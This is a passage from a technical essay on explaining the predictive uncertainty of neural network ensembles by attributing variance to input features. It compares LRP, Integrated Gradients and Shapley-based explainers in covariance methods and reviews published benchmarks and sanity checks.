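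LRP does not always have this property. The members 4x₁ − 3x₂ and 6x₁ − 3x₂ differ only in their use of x₁. At the input (1, 1) they predict 1 and 3, so s² is 1. LRP-0 gives (4, −3) and (6, −3), which correctly leaves x₂ with zero variance. LRP-γ with γ = 1 gives (1.6, −0.6) and (4, −1), so the variances are 1.44 and 0.04 and the covariance is −0.24. The matrix still adds up to 1, but x₂ now appears as a source of uncertainty on the diagonal and gets −0.2 in the marginal summary. With γ = 0.2, the value Bley and colleagues used in their benchmarks, the variance of x₂ is about 0.06.

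Bykov, Höhne and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks*, proved the corresponding result for averages. For gradients, IG and LRP-0 in ReLU networks, the average of the members' explanations equals the explanation of their average prediction at almost every input. This saves memory, because a program can explain the members one by one instead of holding them all at once. The theorem does not cover LRP-γ or LRP-ε, so it establishes linearity only for LRP-0, the LRP rule people least like to use in deep networks.

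### What random sampling adds

A stochastic explainer creates differences between members that are unrelated to their predictions. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (Bykov, Müller and colleagues, 2020) describes the distribution of explanations in two stages, first drawing a network and then drawing an explanation of it. With a deterministic explainer, the second stage has only one possible result. With a stochastic one, the total variance is the variance between networks plus the average variance within a network.

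The size of the second part follows from elementary statistics. Suppose the estimated attribution of feature i in member m is R_im + e_im, where the errors e_im are independent across members, with mean zero and variance τ². The expected diagonal entry for the feature is then

Var_m(R_im) + τ²·(M − 1)/M.

The factor (M − 1)/M arises because the M errors are measured from their own average, which absorbs part of their variation. With ten members, the extra term is 0.9τ². A larger ensemble raises the term towards τ², but drawing more samples for each explanation reduces it. Sarpong and Commey note that the variance of sampled Shapley values is inversely proportional to the number of orders drawn.

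An artificial ensemble shows how this noise can swamp the ranking. Let ten members compute

y_m = 10·x₁·x₂ + w_m·x₃,

with w_m equal to 1.5 in five of them and 2.5 in the other five. At the input (1, 1, 1), s² is 0.25, and all of it comes from x₃. Starting from a zero baseline, a Shapley calculation gives the 10 from the product to whichever of x₁ and x₂ it adds later. With 25 random orders per member, the estimate for x₁ has a mean of 5 and a variance of 1.

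| Shapley calculation | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact values, diagonal | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| New orders for each member, expected diagonal | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.25 |
| New orders for each member, expected marginal summary | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Same orders for every member, diagonal | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

When each member gets its own orders, the diagonal ranks the two features all members agree on above the one they differ on. Even reducing the noise to the level of x₃ would take 90 orders per member.

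The marginal summary avoids this bias because the errors cancel. In every order, the contributions add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline, so any excess for x₁ is a shortfall for x₂. Sampled Shapley values therefore conserve the output in the same sense as IG, however few orders one draws. KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by regression, ensures this by constraining the contributions to add up to the correct total. An individual run of the marginal summary is still noisy, but the noise doesn't systematically favour some features.

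Chiaburu and colleagues observed a noise floor of this kind in a related setting. They found that LIME and KernelSHAP explanations kept varying no matter how small the random changes to the input were, and they attributed this to the sampling.

Drawing the random orders once and using them for every member is a remedy that takes little computation (last row of the table). The sampling error in x₁ is then identical in all ten explanations and drops out of the variance. With a fixed list of orders, the explainer is in effect deterministic, and it is linear in the model. The variance can still be inaccurate when the members differ in the strength of an interaction. If x₁ comes later in 60 percent of the orders instead of half, its share of every interaction with x₂ is 20 percent too large, and the variance from these interactions is 44 percent too large. Using each order together with its reverse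 removes this error for pairs of features.

With few features, Shapley values can be calculated exactly, without sampling. For the 11 features of the wine data that Schiller and colleagues used, this takes 20,480 evaluations of a small network for ten members, which is practical. Sarpong and Commey consider exact calculation generally infeasible above 20 features.

Sharing the random samples would also help LIME. Its regression coefficients are linear in the outputs it fits, as long as it uses the same perturbed inputs and selected features for every member. But the coefficients need not add up to the prediction, so LIME would still be unsuitable for dividing s² even if it were perfectly repeatable. For sampled Shapley values, however, the objection of Schiller and colleagues applies only to the way they are usually computed.

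### What determinism does not guarantee

Plain gradients are deterministic and linear, but they do not conserve the output. Suppose the weights of two linear members differ from their average by 1 for x₁ and by 2 for x₂, and the input is (10, 0). The predictions then differ from their average by 10, so s² is 100, and x₂ contributes nothing to it because its value is zero. The variances of the gradients are 1 and 4, so they rank x₂ above x₁. They measure how much the members disagree about the effect of an equal change in each feature, which can be useful to know but does not explain s².

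Determinism, linearity and conservation together do not guarantee a sensible explanation of uncertainty. An explainer that assigns the whole output to the first pixel of every image has all three properties. The entries of its covariance matrix correctly sum to the variance s², but the matrix attributes all of that variance to the first pixel. Ruling this out requires a further property, such as assigning zero to a feature that the function does not use.

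A more realistic problem is that a deterministic explanation can jump when the model changes slightly. Take the two-neuron network again, with a small constant b in the second neuron:

f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + 2·ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + b).

One member has b = 0.05 and the other has b = −0.05. At the input (2, 2), they predict 4.1 and 4, so s² is only 0.0025. The second neuron is active in the member with b = 0.05 and inactive in the other.

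| Explainer | First member | Second member | Diagonal summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG, zero baseline | 6, −2 | 2, 2 | 4, 4 |
| LRP-0 | 6, −2 | 2, 2 | 4, 4 |
| LRP-γ, γ = 1 | 2.19, 1.90 | 2, 2 | 0.009, 0.002 |

The diagonal of IG is 1,600 times s² for each feature, and repeating the computation would not reveal a problem, because every run gives the same numbers. The covariance cancels these large variances, so the marginal summary is zero. LRP-γ violates linearity but keeps the diagonal on roughly the scale of s². Smoothness can therefore matter more than exact linearity for the diagonal summary, which is a better argument for LRP-γ than the one Schiller and colleagues give.

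### Disagreement that never reaches the features

IG's attributions add up to F_m(x) − F_m(x′), where F_m is member m's output function and x′ is the baseline. Its covariance matrix therefore adds up to

Var_m(F_m(x) − F_m(x′)),

which differs from s² if the members disagree about the baseline. Consider the members x₁ + 1 and x₁ + 3 at x₁ = 4. They predict 5 and 7, so s² is 1, but at a zero baseline they output 1 and 3. IG gives x₁ an attribution of 4 in both cases, and the matrix is zero. The opposite error is also possible. If both members predict 5 but output 1 and 3 at the baseline, s² is zero and the matrix adds up to 1.

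How much this matters depends on the baseline. For standardised tabular data, a baseline of zero is the average of the training data, which is often close to inputs the members were trained on. A black image or an empty text may be unlike anything in the training data, so separately trained networks may give quite different outputs for it. IG's completeness check would not reveal this disagreement, because each member can pass the check perfectly.

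LRP needs no baseline, but it fails on the same pair of members. LRP-0 assigns 4 to x₁ in both members and leaves 1 and 3 on the biases, so it attributes none of the disagreement to x₁. LRP-γ does the same here. The conservation theorem of Bley and colleagues is correct, but it assumes that each explanation is conservative, and their own explainer generally does not meet this condition in a network with biases.

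LRP-ε loses relevance even in networks without biases. Suppose two ensemble members are each a single neuron with no bias, and their outputs are 1 and 3. Setting ε = 1 reduces their total attributions to 0.5 and 2.25. The variance of these totals is 0.77, while the variance of the outputs, s², is 1.

The αβ-rule with α = 2 and β = 1 breaks conservation by doubling the relevance at neurons that receive only positive contributions. *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (2026) restores conservation by using only the positive part of the rule at these neurons.

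That repair works for a single network but is risky with dropout. Suppose a neuron has a relevance of about 3 and receives a contribution of 3 from one input and −0.01 from another. With α = 2 and β = 1, the inputs get about 6 and −3. If dropout removes the negative contribution, the repaired rule gives the remaining input 3, half its previous attribution, although the neuron's output has hardly changed. If this happened in half of the passes, each input's attribution would have a variance of about 2.25, even though there would be almost no predictive uncertainty to explain.

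For the disagreement that biases, baselines and ε absorb, there is a simple accounting remedy, though neither Bley and colleagues nor Schiller and colleagues propose it. Compute the leftover for each member,

L_m = y_m − Σ_i R_im,

and add it to the covariance matrix as if it were one more feature. The matrix then adds up to s² for any explainer. In the example with predictions of 5 and 7, the leftover has a variance of 1 and x₁ has none, which tells the user that the members disagree about the general level and not about the feature. If the leftover accounts for most of s² in practice, the heatmap explains little of the uncertainty and should not be shown without it.

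### One dropout mask for the whole path

Under Monte Carlo dropout, each ensemble member has its own set of dropped neurons, called a mask. LRP's single forward and backward pass share a mask. But if dropout draws a new mask for each gradient on IG's path, the result doesn't explain any single member.

Sampling a new dropout mask at each point on the IG path also understates the uncertainty. Suppose a feature contributes 10 to the output through one neuron, which dropout removes with probability 0.1. The variance of the prediction is 0.1 × 0.9 × 10² = 9. If the whole path uses one mask, the IG attribution is either 10 or 0, and its variance is also 9. If each of 50 points uses a new mask, the attribution is an average over 50 masks, so its variance falls to 0.18. Using more steps, which normally makes IG more accurate, would reduce the variance further.

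Resetting the random number generator before each explanation may not keep the dropout mask fixed along the path, because programs often process the points of the path as a batch and dropout usually draws a separate mask for each item. The safe procedure is to draw the mask once, store it and apply it at every point, including the baseline. The attributions should then add up to that member's F_m(x) − F_m(x′), which provides a check.

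### Members that compute the same function

If two ensemble members compute the same function, they agree on every input, so a sound uncertainty attribution should be zero. IG always meets this requirement because it is implementation invariant, but LRP may violate it. For example, two equivalent networks from You et al. multiply the same three factors in a different order and get the LRP attributions (6, 6, 12) and (12, 6, 6). An ensemble of the two has a diagonal summary of (9, 0, 9), although s² is zero. The attributions of the first and last factors have a covariance of −9, which cancels their variances, so the covariance matrix sums to zero and the marginal summary is zero for each factor.

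*Explaining Hyperbolic Neural Networks via Geometry-Aware Relevance Propagation* (2026) calls for a rule that gives each factor the same relevance regardless of how the multiplications are grouped. For factors greater than 1, dividing relevance in proportion to their logarithms would do this. The factors 2, 3 and 4 would then get about 5.2, 8.3 and 10.5 of the total of 24 in either network, and their diagonal uncertainty would be zero.

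The members of an ordinary ensemble share one architecture, so they multiply in the same order, but their weights can differ. One harmless difference is the order of the neurons within a layer, which affects no LRP rule. Another is the scale of a ReLU neuron's weights, which does not affect LRP-0, LRP-γ or the αβ-rule. These rules depend on the proportions between contributions to a neuron, and rescaling preserves these proportions.

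LRP-ε is the exception. In the earlier example, where the second neuron is rescaled by 9 and ε is 1, the attribution at (2, 1) changes from (3.5, −0.25) to (5.1, −1.05). An ensemble of the original and the rescaled network would have attribution variances of 0.64 and 0.16. The entries of its covariance matrix would add up to 0.16, so even the total would be wrong. The error should be small if ε is much smaller than the neurons' inputs, but then ε also does little to suppress noise.

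Networks with the same architecture can also compute the same function in ways that differ by more than order and scale, as do the two networks that find the smaller of two numbers. At (1, 3), their αβ attributions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which give each feature a diagonal uncertainty of 0.25. The different strategies may justify different explanations of a single prediction, but they do not justify attributing uncertainty to the features, because the two networks agree on every non-negative input and there is no uncertainty in the prediction to explain.

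### Doubt about the prediction and doubt about the explanation

Several groups compute the same variances but interpret them as uncertainty about the explanation. Bykov and colleagues (2020) ran LRP on 100 dropout versions of a network and showed percentiles of each pixel's relevance. A pixel that is positive in the 5th percentile has positive relevance in 95 percent of the explanations. In a photograph of a castle, a lamppost also had positive relevance under ordinary LRP, but not in the 5th percentile. In pixel-flipping tests on digits and photographs, the 5th percentile identified the most relevant pixels more accurately than ordinary LRP.

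Bykov and colleagues (2021) tested this approach on images of digits against photographic backgrounds, using 100 separately trained networks. The digit received 94 percent of the positive relevance in the average explanation, almost 100 percent in the 5th percentile and 77 percent in the 95th. But the 5th percentile also missed much of the digit. For one picture of trousers, the explanations from a dropout network fell into seven groups, which Bykov and colleagues interpret as different strategies. A variance cannot show such groups, so the full set of explanations can be more informative than the covariance matrix.

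Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Gradient-based Explanations in Neural Networks*, state that the uncertainty of an explanation is "unrelated" to explaining the uncertainty of a prediction. They divide the standard deviation of each feature's attributions by their mean, a ratio known as the coefficient of variation. This ranks features very differently from the covariance method. In the house-price ensemble whose members disagree about size, the size attributions of 210, 240 and 270 have a coefficient of 0.10 and a variance of 600. A minor feature with attributions of 0, 1 and 2 would have a coefficient of 0.82 but a variance of only 0.67. The coefficient therefore indicates which attributions are unreliable, even when they vary too little to change the prediction much.

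*Sanity Checks for Explanation Uncertainty* (2024) likewise treats a high spread as a sign of a poor explanation. Under the covariance method, a high spread could instead mean that the explainer has correctly found the source of the uncertainty, and the spread alone is not enough to tell which is the case.

The two quantities are, however, related through the off-diagonal entries. Chiaburu and colleagues measure the uncertainty of an explanation by the sum of the diagonal, scaled by the size of the explanation and the number of features. If the explainer conserves each prediction, s² is the unscaled sum plus all the off-diagonal entries, so s² equals the unscaled sum only when those entries add up to zero.

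The diagonal sum can be larger or smaller than s². The earlier ensemble with explanations (2, 1) and (4, −1) has a diagonal sum of 2 but an s² of zero. In an ensemble with 100 features, each attribution might be 0.9 in the first member and 1.1 in the second. Each attribution is then fairly stable and the diagonal sum is only 1, but the prediction is very uncertain, since the members predict 90 and 110 and s² is 100.

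Which model the user relies on also affects whether the spread of attributions across an ensemble makes the explanation uncertain. If the user relies on the ensemble's average prediction and the explainer is linear, the average attribution is exactly the attribution of that prediction, and differences between members do not make it uncertain. If the user relies on one network and treats the others as equally plausible alternatives, the spread shows how much the explanation depends on the choice of network.

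An estimate of how much a LIME explanation might change on the next run should include the variation caused by random sampling. An analysis of why the networks disagree should remove this variation, because it would appear even if all the networks were identical. Using the same random samples for every network, or a deterministic explainer, removes it.

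## What the experiments measured

If the calculations about sampling noise are right, LRP and IG should work better in the covariance method than LIME or sampled Shapley values. Schiller and colleagues tested this prediction directly. In an earlier benchmark, Bley and colleagues tested whether the covariance method ranks features better than applying an ordinary explainer to s². Both studies used feature flipping, so their results depend on what that test can detect.

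### How feature flipping works

Feature flipping adapts pixel flipping to uncertainty. It ranks the features by their uncertainty attributions, removes them in that order, and recomputes s² after each removal. A good ranking makes s² fall quickly, so a smaller area under the s² curve is better.

The two linear models with the explanations (2, 1) and (5, 0) predict 3 and 5, so s² is 1. Setting feature 1 to zero changes the predictions to 1 and 0 and lowers s² to 0.25. Removing feature 2 as well brings s² to zero, and the average of the three values is 0.42. If feature 2 is removed first, the predictions become 2 and 5 and s² rises to 2.25. The average is then 1.08, so a poor ranking can score above 1.

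On real data, the result also depends on what replaces a removed value. Bley and colleagues draw the replacement from an estimated distribution conditioned on the features not yet removed. For example, if the test removes the size of a ten-room house, the new size is plausible for a house with ten rooms.

### The benchmark on seven datasets

The seven datasets cover temperature forecasts, Californian house prices, French electricity prices, a simulated robot arm (kin8nm), bicycle rentals in Seoul, wine ratings and the release years of songs. For each one, Bley and colleagues trained ten networks with hidden layers of 900, 600 and 300 neurons. They also trained a single network of the same size with a dropout rate of 0.1 and sampled ten versions of it. They then averaged the flipping scores of the 100 test inputs with the highest s². These are the averages over the seven datasets:

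| Method | Deep ensembles | Monte Carlo dropout |
|---|---|---|
| CovLRP, diagonal | 0.269 | 0.354 |
| CovLRP, marginal | 0.284 | 0.382 |
| LRP on s² | 0.288 | 0.398 |
| CovGI, diagonal | 0.291 | 0.371 |
| Sampled Shapley values of s² | 0.303 | 0.438 |
| IG on s² | 0.333 | 0.422 |
| Gradient × Input on s² | 0.338 | 0.432 |
| CovGI, marginal | 0.343 | 0.434 |
| Sensitivity analysis (derivatives of s²) | 0.482 | 0.510 |

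The scores come from the 2024 preprint. Bley and colleagues describe the same kind of benchmark and draw the same conclusion in the abstract of the 2025 journal version, but they give no numbers there.

The diagonal of CovLRP beat IG on s² in all 14 combinations of dataset and ensemble type, and it beat LRP on s² in 13 and tied in the other. Sampled Shapley values did best on kin8nm with a deep ensemble, scoring 0.357 against 0.375, and the diagonal of CovGI did best by a narrow margin on the bicycle data with dropout. There are no error bars, and each dataset had only one deep ensemble, but such a consistent result is unlikely to be luck.

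It is less clear that the covariance itself caused the improvement. With Gradient × Input, the marginal summary scored about the same as direct attribution (0.343 and 0.338), as expected, since the two differ only by a factor of two and by the disagreement that biases absorb. The improvement to 0.291 came entirely from discarding the interactions. The covariance matrix helps because it separates out the interactions so that they can be discarded, which direct attribution cannot do.

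In the house-price example, LRP applied to s² attributed the uncertainty to size even when the members disagreed only about age. Yet its benchmark score was only 7 percent worse than the best. Perhaps predictions and uncertainty in these datasets depend mostly on the same features. The benchmark had no control that could settle this, such as a random order or an explanation of the mean prediction.

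The benchmark tests IG only as a direct explanation of s², with the training mean as its baseline. Bley and colleagues did not compute a covariance of IG explanations, so the gap of 0.064 between IG and the best method reflects both a different explainer and the use of a covariance. For Gradient × Input, switching from direct attribution to the covariance diagonal improved the score by 0.047 without changing the explainer. The benchmark therefore gives little reason to prefer LRP to IG as the explainer inside the covariance. Montavon and Samek, who co-wrote the benchmark paper, also helped invent LRP. However, the team used the same γ of 0.2 for every dataset, which limits how far they could have tuned LRP to the test.

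### Why the diagonal won

Bley and colleagues suggest, as an explanation, that interactions become unreliable as the test moves away from the original input. A linear ensemble with three features illustrates this. Suppose the features' own variances are 9, 2 and 1, and features 1 and 3 have a covariance of 2, so s² is 9 + 2 + 1 + 2 × 2 = 16. The diagonal summary is (9, 2, 1) and the marginal summary is (11, 2, 3). Both rank feature 1 highest, and removing it lowers s² to 3. The marginal summary ranks feature 3 next because of its interaction with feature 1, but that interaction disappeared when feature 1 was removed. Removing feature 3 second therefore leaves an s² of 2, whereas removing feature 2 second, following the diagonal summary, leaves 1.

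The marginal summary does better when features cancel each other. For example, if three features have variances of 1, 3 and 3, and the last two have a covariance of −3, s² is 1. Ranking by the diagonal removes one of the cancelling features first, which raises s² to 4. Ranking by the marginal summary removes feature 1 first, which lowers s² to zero. Although s² later rises to 3, the marginal summary still has the better average score.

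Choosing the 100 inputs with the highest s² makes such cancellation less likely, because s² is highest where the members' differences add up. The benchmark therefore probably contains few inputs for which the members make similar predictions for different reasons, which are the cases where the diagonal is most misleading.

The benchmark uses highly uncertain inputs, and the explanations that go into the covariance may be least accurate for these. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that removing the features SHAP ranked as important changed predictions much less when epistemic uncertainty was high than when it was low, though LRP may behave differently. Testing highly uncertain inputs still makes sense because they are the ones users most want explained, but the scores may not apply to ordinary inputs.

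### Putting IG inside the covariance

Schiller and colleagues filled one of the gaps by using five explainers, including IG, inside the covariance method and scoring the diagonal summary. They predicted wine ratings from 11 features with a small network that had two hidden layers of 50 neurons. They repeated the experiment on five splits of the data with 100 randomly chosen test inputs each. Their eight metrics gave these averages with Monte Carlo dropout:

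| Metric | Better | LRP | IG | Gradient × Input | Sampled Shapley | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature flipping | Low | 1.115 | 1.119 | 1.124 | 1.219 | 1.209 |
| Repeatability (Spearman) | High | 0.961 | 0.967 | 0.966 | 0.005 | 0.128 |
| Repeatability (cosine) | High | 0.976 | 0.979 | 0.979 | 0.964 | 0.947 |
| Complexity | Low | 1.722 | 1.704 | 1.695 | 2.378 | 2.356 |
| Relative input stability | Low | 24.1 | 25.9 | 26.2 | 4.5 | 510.4 |
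| Relative rank improvement | High | 0.715 | 0.719 | 0.719 | −0.498 | −2.012 |
| Conveyance similarity (cosine) | High | 0.873 | 0.916 | 0.711 | 0.626 | 0.682 |
| Conveyance similarity (Spearman) | High | 0.875 | 0.899 | 0.689 | 0.041 | 0.156 |

Repeatability is the average similarity between uncertainty attributions from repeated runs on the same input. LRP and IG score slightly below 1 because of the dropout. Spearman's correlation compares only the order of the features, while cosine similarity compares the proportions of their values. For sampled Shapley values, the order is essentially random from one run to the next, but the cosine similarity is almost as high as for LRP.

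The complexity scores explain the discrepancy. Complexity is the entropy of the features' shares of the attribution, so with 11 features it reaches its maximum of ln 11, or about 2.40, when all shares are equal. Sampled Shapley values score 2.378, which is equivalent to an even split among 10.8 features, compared with 5.6 features for LRP. Two sets of 11 equal values with independent random errors of about 19 percent would have a cosine similarity of 0.964 and an average rank correlation of zero. One would expect this if sampling noise of about the same size in every feature hid the differences between features.

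Relative input stability, the one metric on which sampled Shapley values did best, fits the same explanation. It divides the relative change in the attribution by the relative change in the input and takes the largest ratio from up to 50 slightly altered inputs, counting only those that leave s² nearly the same. An almost uniform attribution cannot change much in relative terms. LRP and IG give some features very small values, so a tiny change can be large relative to them. Schiller and colleagues also found that a few extreme cases drove the averages, which makes this metric a poor basis for choosing a method.

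### Moving one feature out of range

Relative rank improvement measures how far a feature rises in the ranking when its value is made abnormal. Schiller and colleagues set each wine feature in turn to four standard deviations above its mean and computed (old rank − new rank) / old rank. A feature that moves from fifth place to first scores 0.8, and one that drops from first to third scores −2.

A fall in rank lowers the score more than the opposite rise increases it. If two features swap first and fourth place, the one that rises scores 0.75 and the one that falls scores −3, for an average of about −1.1. With 11 features and random ranks, the expected score is about −0.65. The −0.498 for sampled Shapley values is close to that, so it doesn't show that abnormal features lose attribution. LIME's −2.012 is too low for random ranking to explain.

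LRP, IG and Gradient × Input scored well partly because of how they calculate attributions. In a linear ensemble with standardised inputs, all three multiply a weight by the feature's value, so moving a feature from 1 to 4 multiplies the variance of its attribution by 16. Exact Shapley values with a zero baseline would show the same increase, which again suggests that the sampled version failed because of noise.

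### Comparing an explainer with its own approximation

Uncertainty conveyance similarity compares the sampled attributions with the approximate dropout formula, which adapts a linearisation by Chiaburu and colleagues. Because the formula uses the derivatives of the explainer being evaluated, a high score means only that the explainer responds almost linearly when neurons drop out. An explainer that always assigned the whole output to the first feature would score a perfect 1 whenever there was any variance to explain. LIME and sampled Shapley values are at a further disadvantage because the formula does not account for their sampling noise.

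A method that is linear in the model does not necessarily score high. Gradient × Input is linear, but its gradients can jump when dropout switches off a neuron in an earlier layer, and it scored only 0.711. Schiller and colleagues applied DropConnect only to the final layer, and with it LRP, IG and Gradient × Input all scored about 0.99. The approximation should be nearly exact in that case, so these scores are stronger evidence that the algebra is correct than that the explanations are good.

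### Results on handwritten digits

Schiller and colleagues also tested a convolutional network on MNIST. They left out LIME and Shapley value sampling because of the computation they require, so GradientSHAP was the only stochastic explainer.

| Metric | LRP | IG | Gradient × Input | GradientSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature flipping, dropout | 0.748 | 0.749 | 0.748 | 0.745 |
| Feature flipping, DropConnect | 0.512 | 0.503 | 0.504 | 0.490 |
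| Repeatability (Spearman), dropout | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Repeatability (cosine), dropout | 0.994 | 0.986 | 0.989 | 0.975 |
| Relative rank improvement, dropout | −0.406 | −0.339 | −0.326 | −0.144 |
| Conveyance similarity (cosine), dropout | 0.949 | 0.548 | 0.083 | 0.854 |

GradientSHAP kept the same pixel order between runs, scored best at flipping and was well ahead of IG on conveyance similarity with dropout. These results are only weak evidence against a simple rule that deterministic explainers are better, because the flipping scores are very close and every method had a rank correlation of 1.000, which suggests that the test cannot distinguish between the methods. Complexity and relative input stability also do little to show which method is better. LRP had the least complex attributions with dropout, at 3.32 against 3.82 to 4.04 for the others, but a compact heatmap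 can still be wrong, and the stability scores were almost all zero.

Every method had negative rank improvement on MNIST. Schiller and colleagues had inverted the colours of small patches, expecting the methods to attribute more uncertainty to the altered pixels. If the network's input codes black as zero, the negative scores may be partly due to how the methods treat zero inputs. Turning a white stroke black gives its pixels zero attribution under Gradient × Input, IG with a black baseline and the usual LRP rules, so they fall from high ranks to low ones, which lowers the score sharply. GradientSHAP's random baselines can give black pixels nonzero attribution, which would fit its less negative score.

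### When removal adds uncertainty

The flipping scores for wine are above 1 with dropout. If these scores are relative to the initial uncertainty, as the discussion by Schiller and colleagues implies, removing features raised s² on average, even with the best ranking. The researchers explain that setting a feature to a baseline value can produce an input unlike the training data, which adds a new source of disagreement among the members. One example is a house with ten rooms whose size is set to the average.

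Bley and colleagues also used wine ratings and a dropout rate of 0.1, but the diagonal of CovLRP scored 0.489 in their benchmark. Replacement values that fit the remaining features probably account for some of the difference. The choice of inputs may also contribute, since almost any change to the most uncertain inputs is likely to make them less unusual, while a randomly chosen input may have little uncertainty to remove. The networks also differed in size, so the two scores are not strictly comparable.

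The gap between explainers also narrowed on wine with dropout, where CovLRP's diagonal was 8 percent better than CovGI's in the first benchmark and less than 1 percent better in the second. Smaller networks have less erratic gradients, so LRP has less to correct.

Sampled Shapley values can serve as an approximate random control, because their ranking of features hardly repeats between runs. LRP's flipping score on the wine dataset was only about 9 percent better than theirs. The advantage was fairly consistent across inputs, but flipping is a weak test of accuracy here because an almost random ranking scored so close to the best one. Switching from dropout to DropConnect lowered LRP's score by 19 percent, so the choice of uncertainty estimate affected the score more than the choice of explainer.

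### What disagreement between metrics means

Schiller and colleagues also tested the metrics themselves, in part by checking whether each metric ranked the explainers in the same order for different inputs. For feature flipping, the average correlation was 0.845 on wine but 0.261 on MNIST. For rank improvement, it was 0.618 on wine and 0.025 on MNIST. An average over MNIST images is therefore a poor guide to which explainer will do best on the next image.

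Another check was whether two explainers do well or badly on the same inputs. For most metrics, the correlations were below 0.5. This is not necessarily a defect, since explainers that work differently may fail on different inputs.

Rank improvement and conveyance similarity are both meant to measure how reliably uncertainty reaches the right features, but they were barely correlated on the wine data. For each explainer, the correlation across inputs stayed within about 0.11 of zero. Schiller and colleagues conclude that the metrics are complementary. The result could also mean that "conveyance" is not a single property, and that a good match with the linear formula does not guarantee that the explainer will find an abnormal feature in a particular input. On average, LRP and IG still scored higher than the two sampling methods on both metrics for the wine data.

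Adding more metrics cannot fix this unless at least one of them has a known right answer. *Concerning Uncertainty* (2026), a survey of explanation methods that take uncertainty into account, calls for unified evaluation principles that connect uncertainty propagation, robustness and human decisions. Neither benchmark measured whether an uncertainty attribution helped anyone make a better decision.

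### Tests with a known cause

Iversen and colleagues provide the clearest ground truth, though for noise rather than disagreement between ensemble members. They added five features to real datasets, made the noise in the outcome depend on them, and counted how many of the five each method ranked among its top five features for each input. On the red wine dataset with the simpler noise, SHAP found 85 percent of them, LRP 62 percent and IG 61 percent. On fully artificial data with complex noise, SHAP found 70 percent, LRP 41 percent and IG 38 percent. SHAP came first or tied for first in all eight settings.

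A stochastic explainer that fails when used in the covariance method can do best when it explains a variance output directly, probably because direct attribution explains a single network. Sampling errors still add noise to the result, but the direct method does not square them and count them as disagreement.

For the images with two digits, LRP put 94 percent of its relevance on the digit that controlled the noise, compared with 54 percent for SHAP and 38 percent for IG. IG put its remaining 62 percent on the digit that controlled the mean. The best explanation method depended on the data even within this one study, where the correct answer was known.

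As an alternative to flipping, Iversen and colleagues also added random noise to the three features each method ranked most important. A useful uncertainty estimate is higher where the model's errors are larger, so they measured how much the noise weakened the correlation between estimated uncertainty and error size. On Ailerons, a dataset with 40 features, the correlation fell by 0.171 for SHAP, 0.139 for IG and 0.083 for LRP. On the artificial data it fell by about 0.16 for all three, and on the small red wine dataset there was no measurable effect for any of them. This test measures whether the estimate has become less informative, so it doesn't require uncertainty to fall when a feature changes.

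*Explainability of Predictive Uncertainty Models Under Drift in the Telecom Domain* (2026) shifts four measures of radio signal quality by known amounts and applies SHAP and LIME to the uncertainty of deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout. Only those four features change, so one can check whether the explanations point to them. The study does not include LRP, IG or covariance.

### The missing experiment

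No independent group appears to have repeated the seven-dataset benchmark. A replication would be useful, but a better experiment would compare the explainers under the same conditions on cases where the cause of the ensemble's disagreement is known, as it was for the photographs with hats and eyeglasses. For example, one could train a deep ensemble on tabular data that excludes every case with a high value for one feature, then test it on the excluded cases.

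The covariance method would run with LRP, IG and three versions of Shapley values, which would be exact, sampled with the same random orders for every member, or sampled with separate orders. Comparing the results with IG applied directly to s² would show whether the covariance helps. A random ranking and an explanation of the mean prediction would serve as controls. If exact Shapley values and those with shared orders matched IG while those with separate orders failed, the poor Shapley results on wine would be due to sampling, and shared orders could fix them.

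## Do repeatable, complete attributions tell the truth about a model?

An explainer that always assigns the whole output to the first pixel is deterministic, linear and conserving, so these properties alone cannot make an attribution true. Sceptics argue that widely used methods have a milder form of this fault, and have looked for it using experiments that destroy what a network has learned and proofs about what can be learned from any complete attribution.

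### Scrambling the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the heatmaps before and after. A heatmap that shows what the network has learned should change. They also trained networks on shuffled labels to more than 95 percent training accuracy and compared their heatmaps with those of normally trained networks.

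Plain gradients passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero at every ReLU during the backward pass, failed. Its heatmaps barely changed no matter how many layers were randomised. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) later reported a bug that had exaggerated this result for the early layers, but in its own experiments the heatmaps still stayed the same when the last layer was randomised.

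The result for IG depended on whether the attributions kept their signs. In one photograph, the outline of a bird remained visible in the IG heatmap after the weights in several blocks of layers were randomised, and the ranking of pixels by absolute attribution stayed similar. The ranking by signed attribution lost its correlation with the original almost as soon as the top layers were random. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, found the same drop after randomising only the last layer. The outline survives because IG multiplies each gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so the picture remains visible whatever the network computes. IG therefore passes the test when the signs are kept, but a person judging by eye could accept a heatmap from an untrained network.

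This warning applies even more strongly to the diagonal summary, because variances are never negative. In an ensemble of untrained linear models whose random weights all have variance v, the diagonal entry for pixel i is v·x_i², so the "uncertainty heatmap" is just the picture with its values squared. The experiment with hats and eyeglasses partly answers this concern, since the relevance inside the masks fell after fine-tuning. An ensemble with random weights would still be an easy control to add to any study that presents such heatmaps.

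### LRP rules that forget the top layers

Sixt and colleagues found a more serious problem with some LRP rules. Under the αβ-rule with α = 1 and β = 0, each layer multiplies the relevance arriving from above by a matrix with no negative entries. The relevance of the inputs is therefore

r₀ = Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Z_n · r_n,

where r_n is the relevance at the output. They proved that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, which turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same map. The top layers can then change the map's overall scale but not its pattern.

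The two-neuron network without biases shows how the information disappears. At the input (2, 1), one unit of relevance at h₁ becomes (2/3, 1/3) at the inputs, and one unit at h₂ becomes (1, 0). The hidden-layer relevances, (1, 0) and (0, 1), differ by 1 in each entry, but the input relevances differ by only 1/3. If ten layers divided relevance like this, the difference would shrink to 1/59,049.

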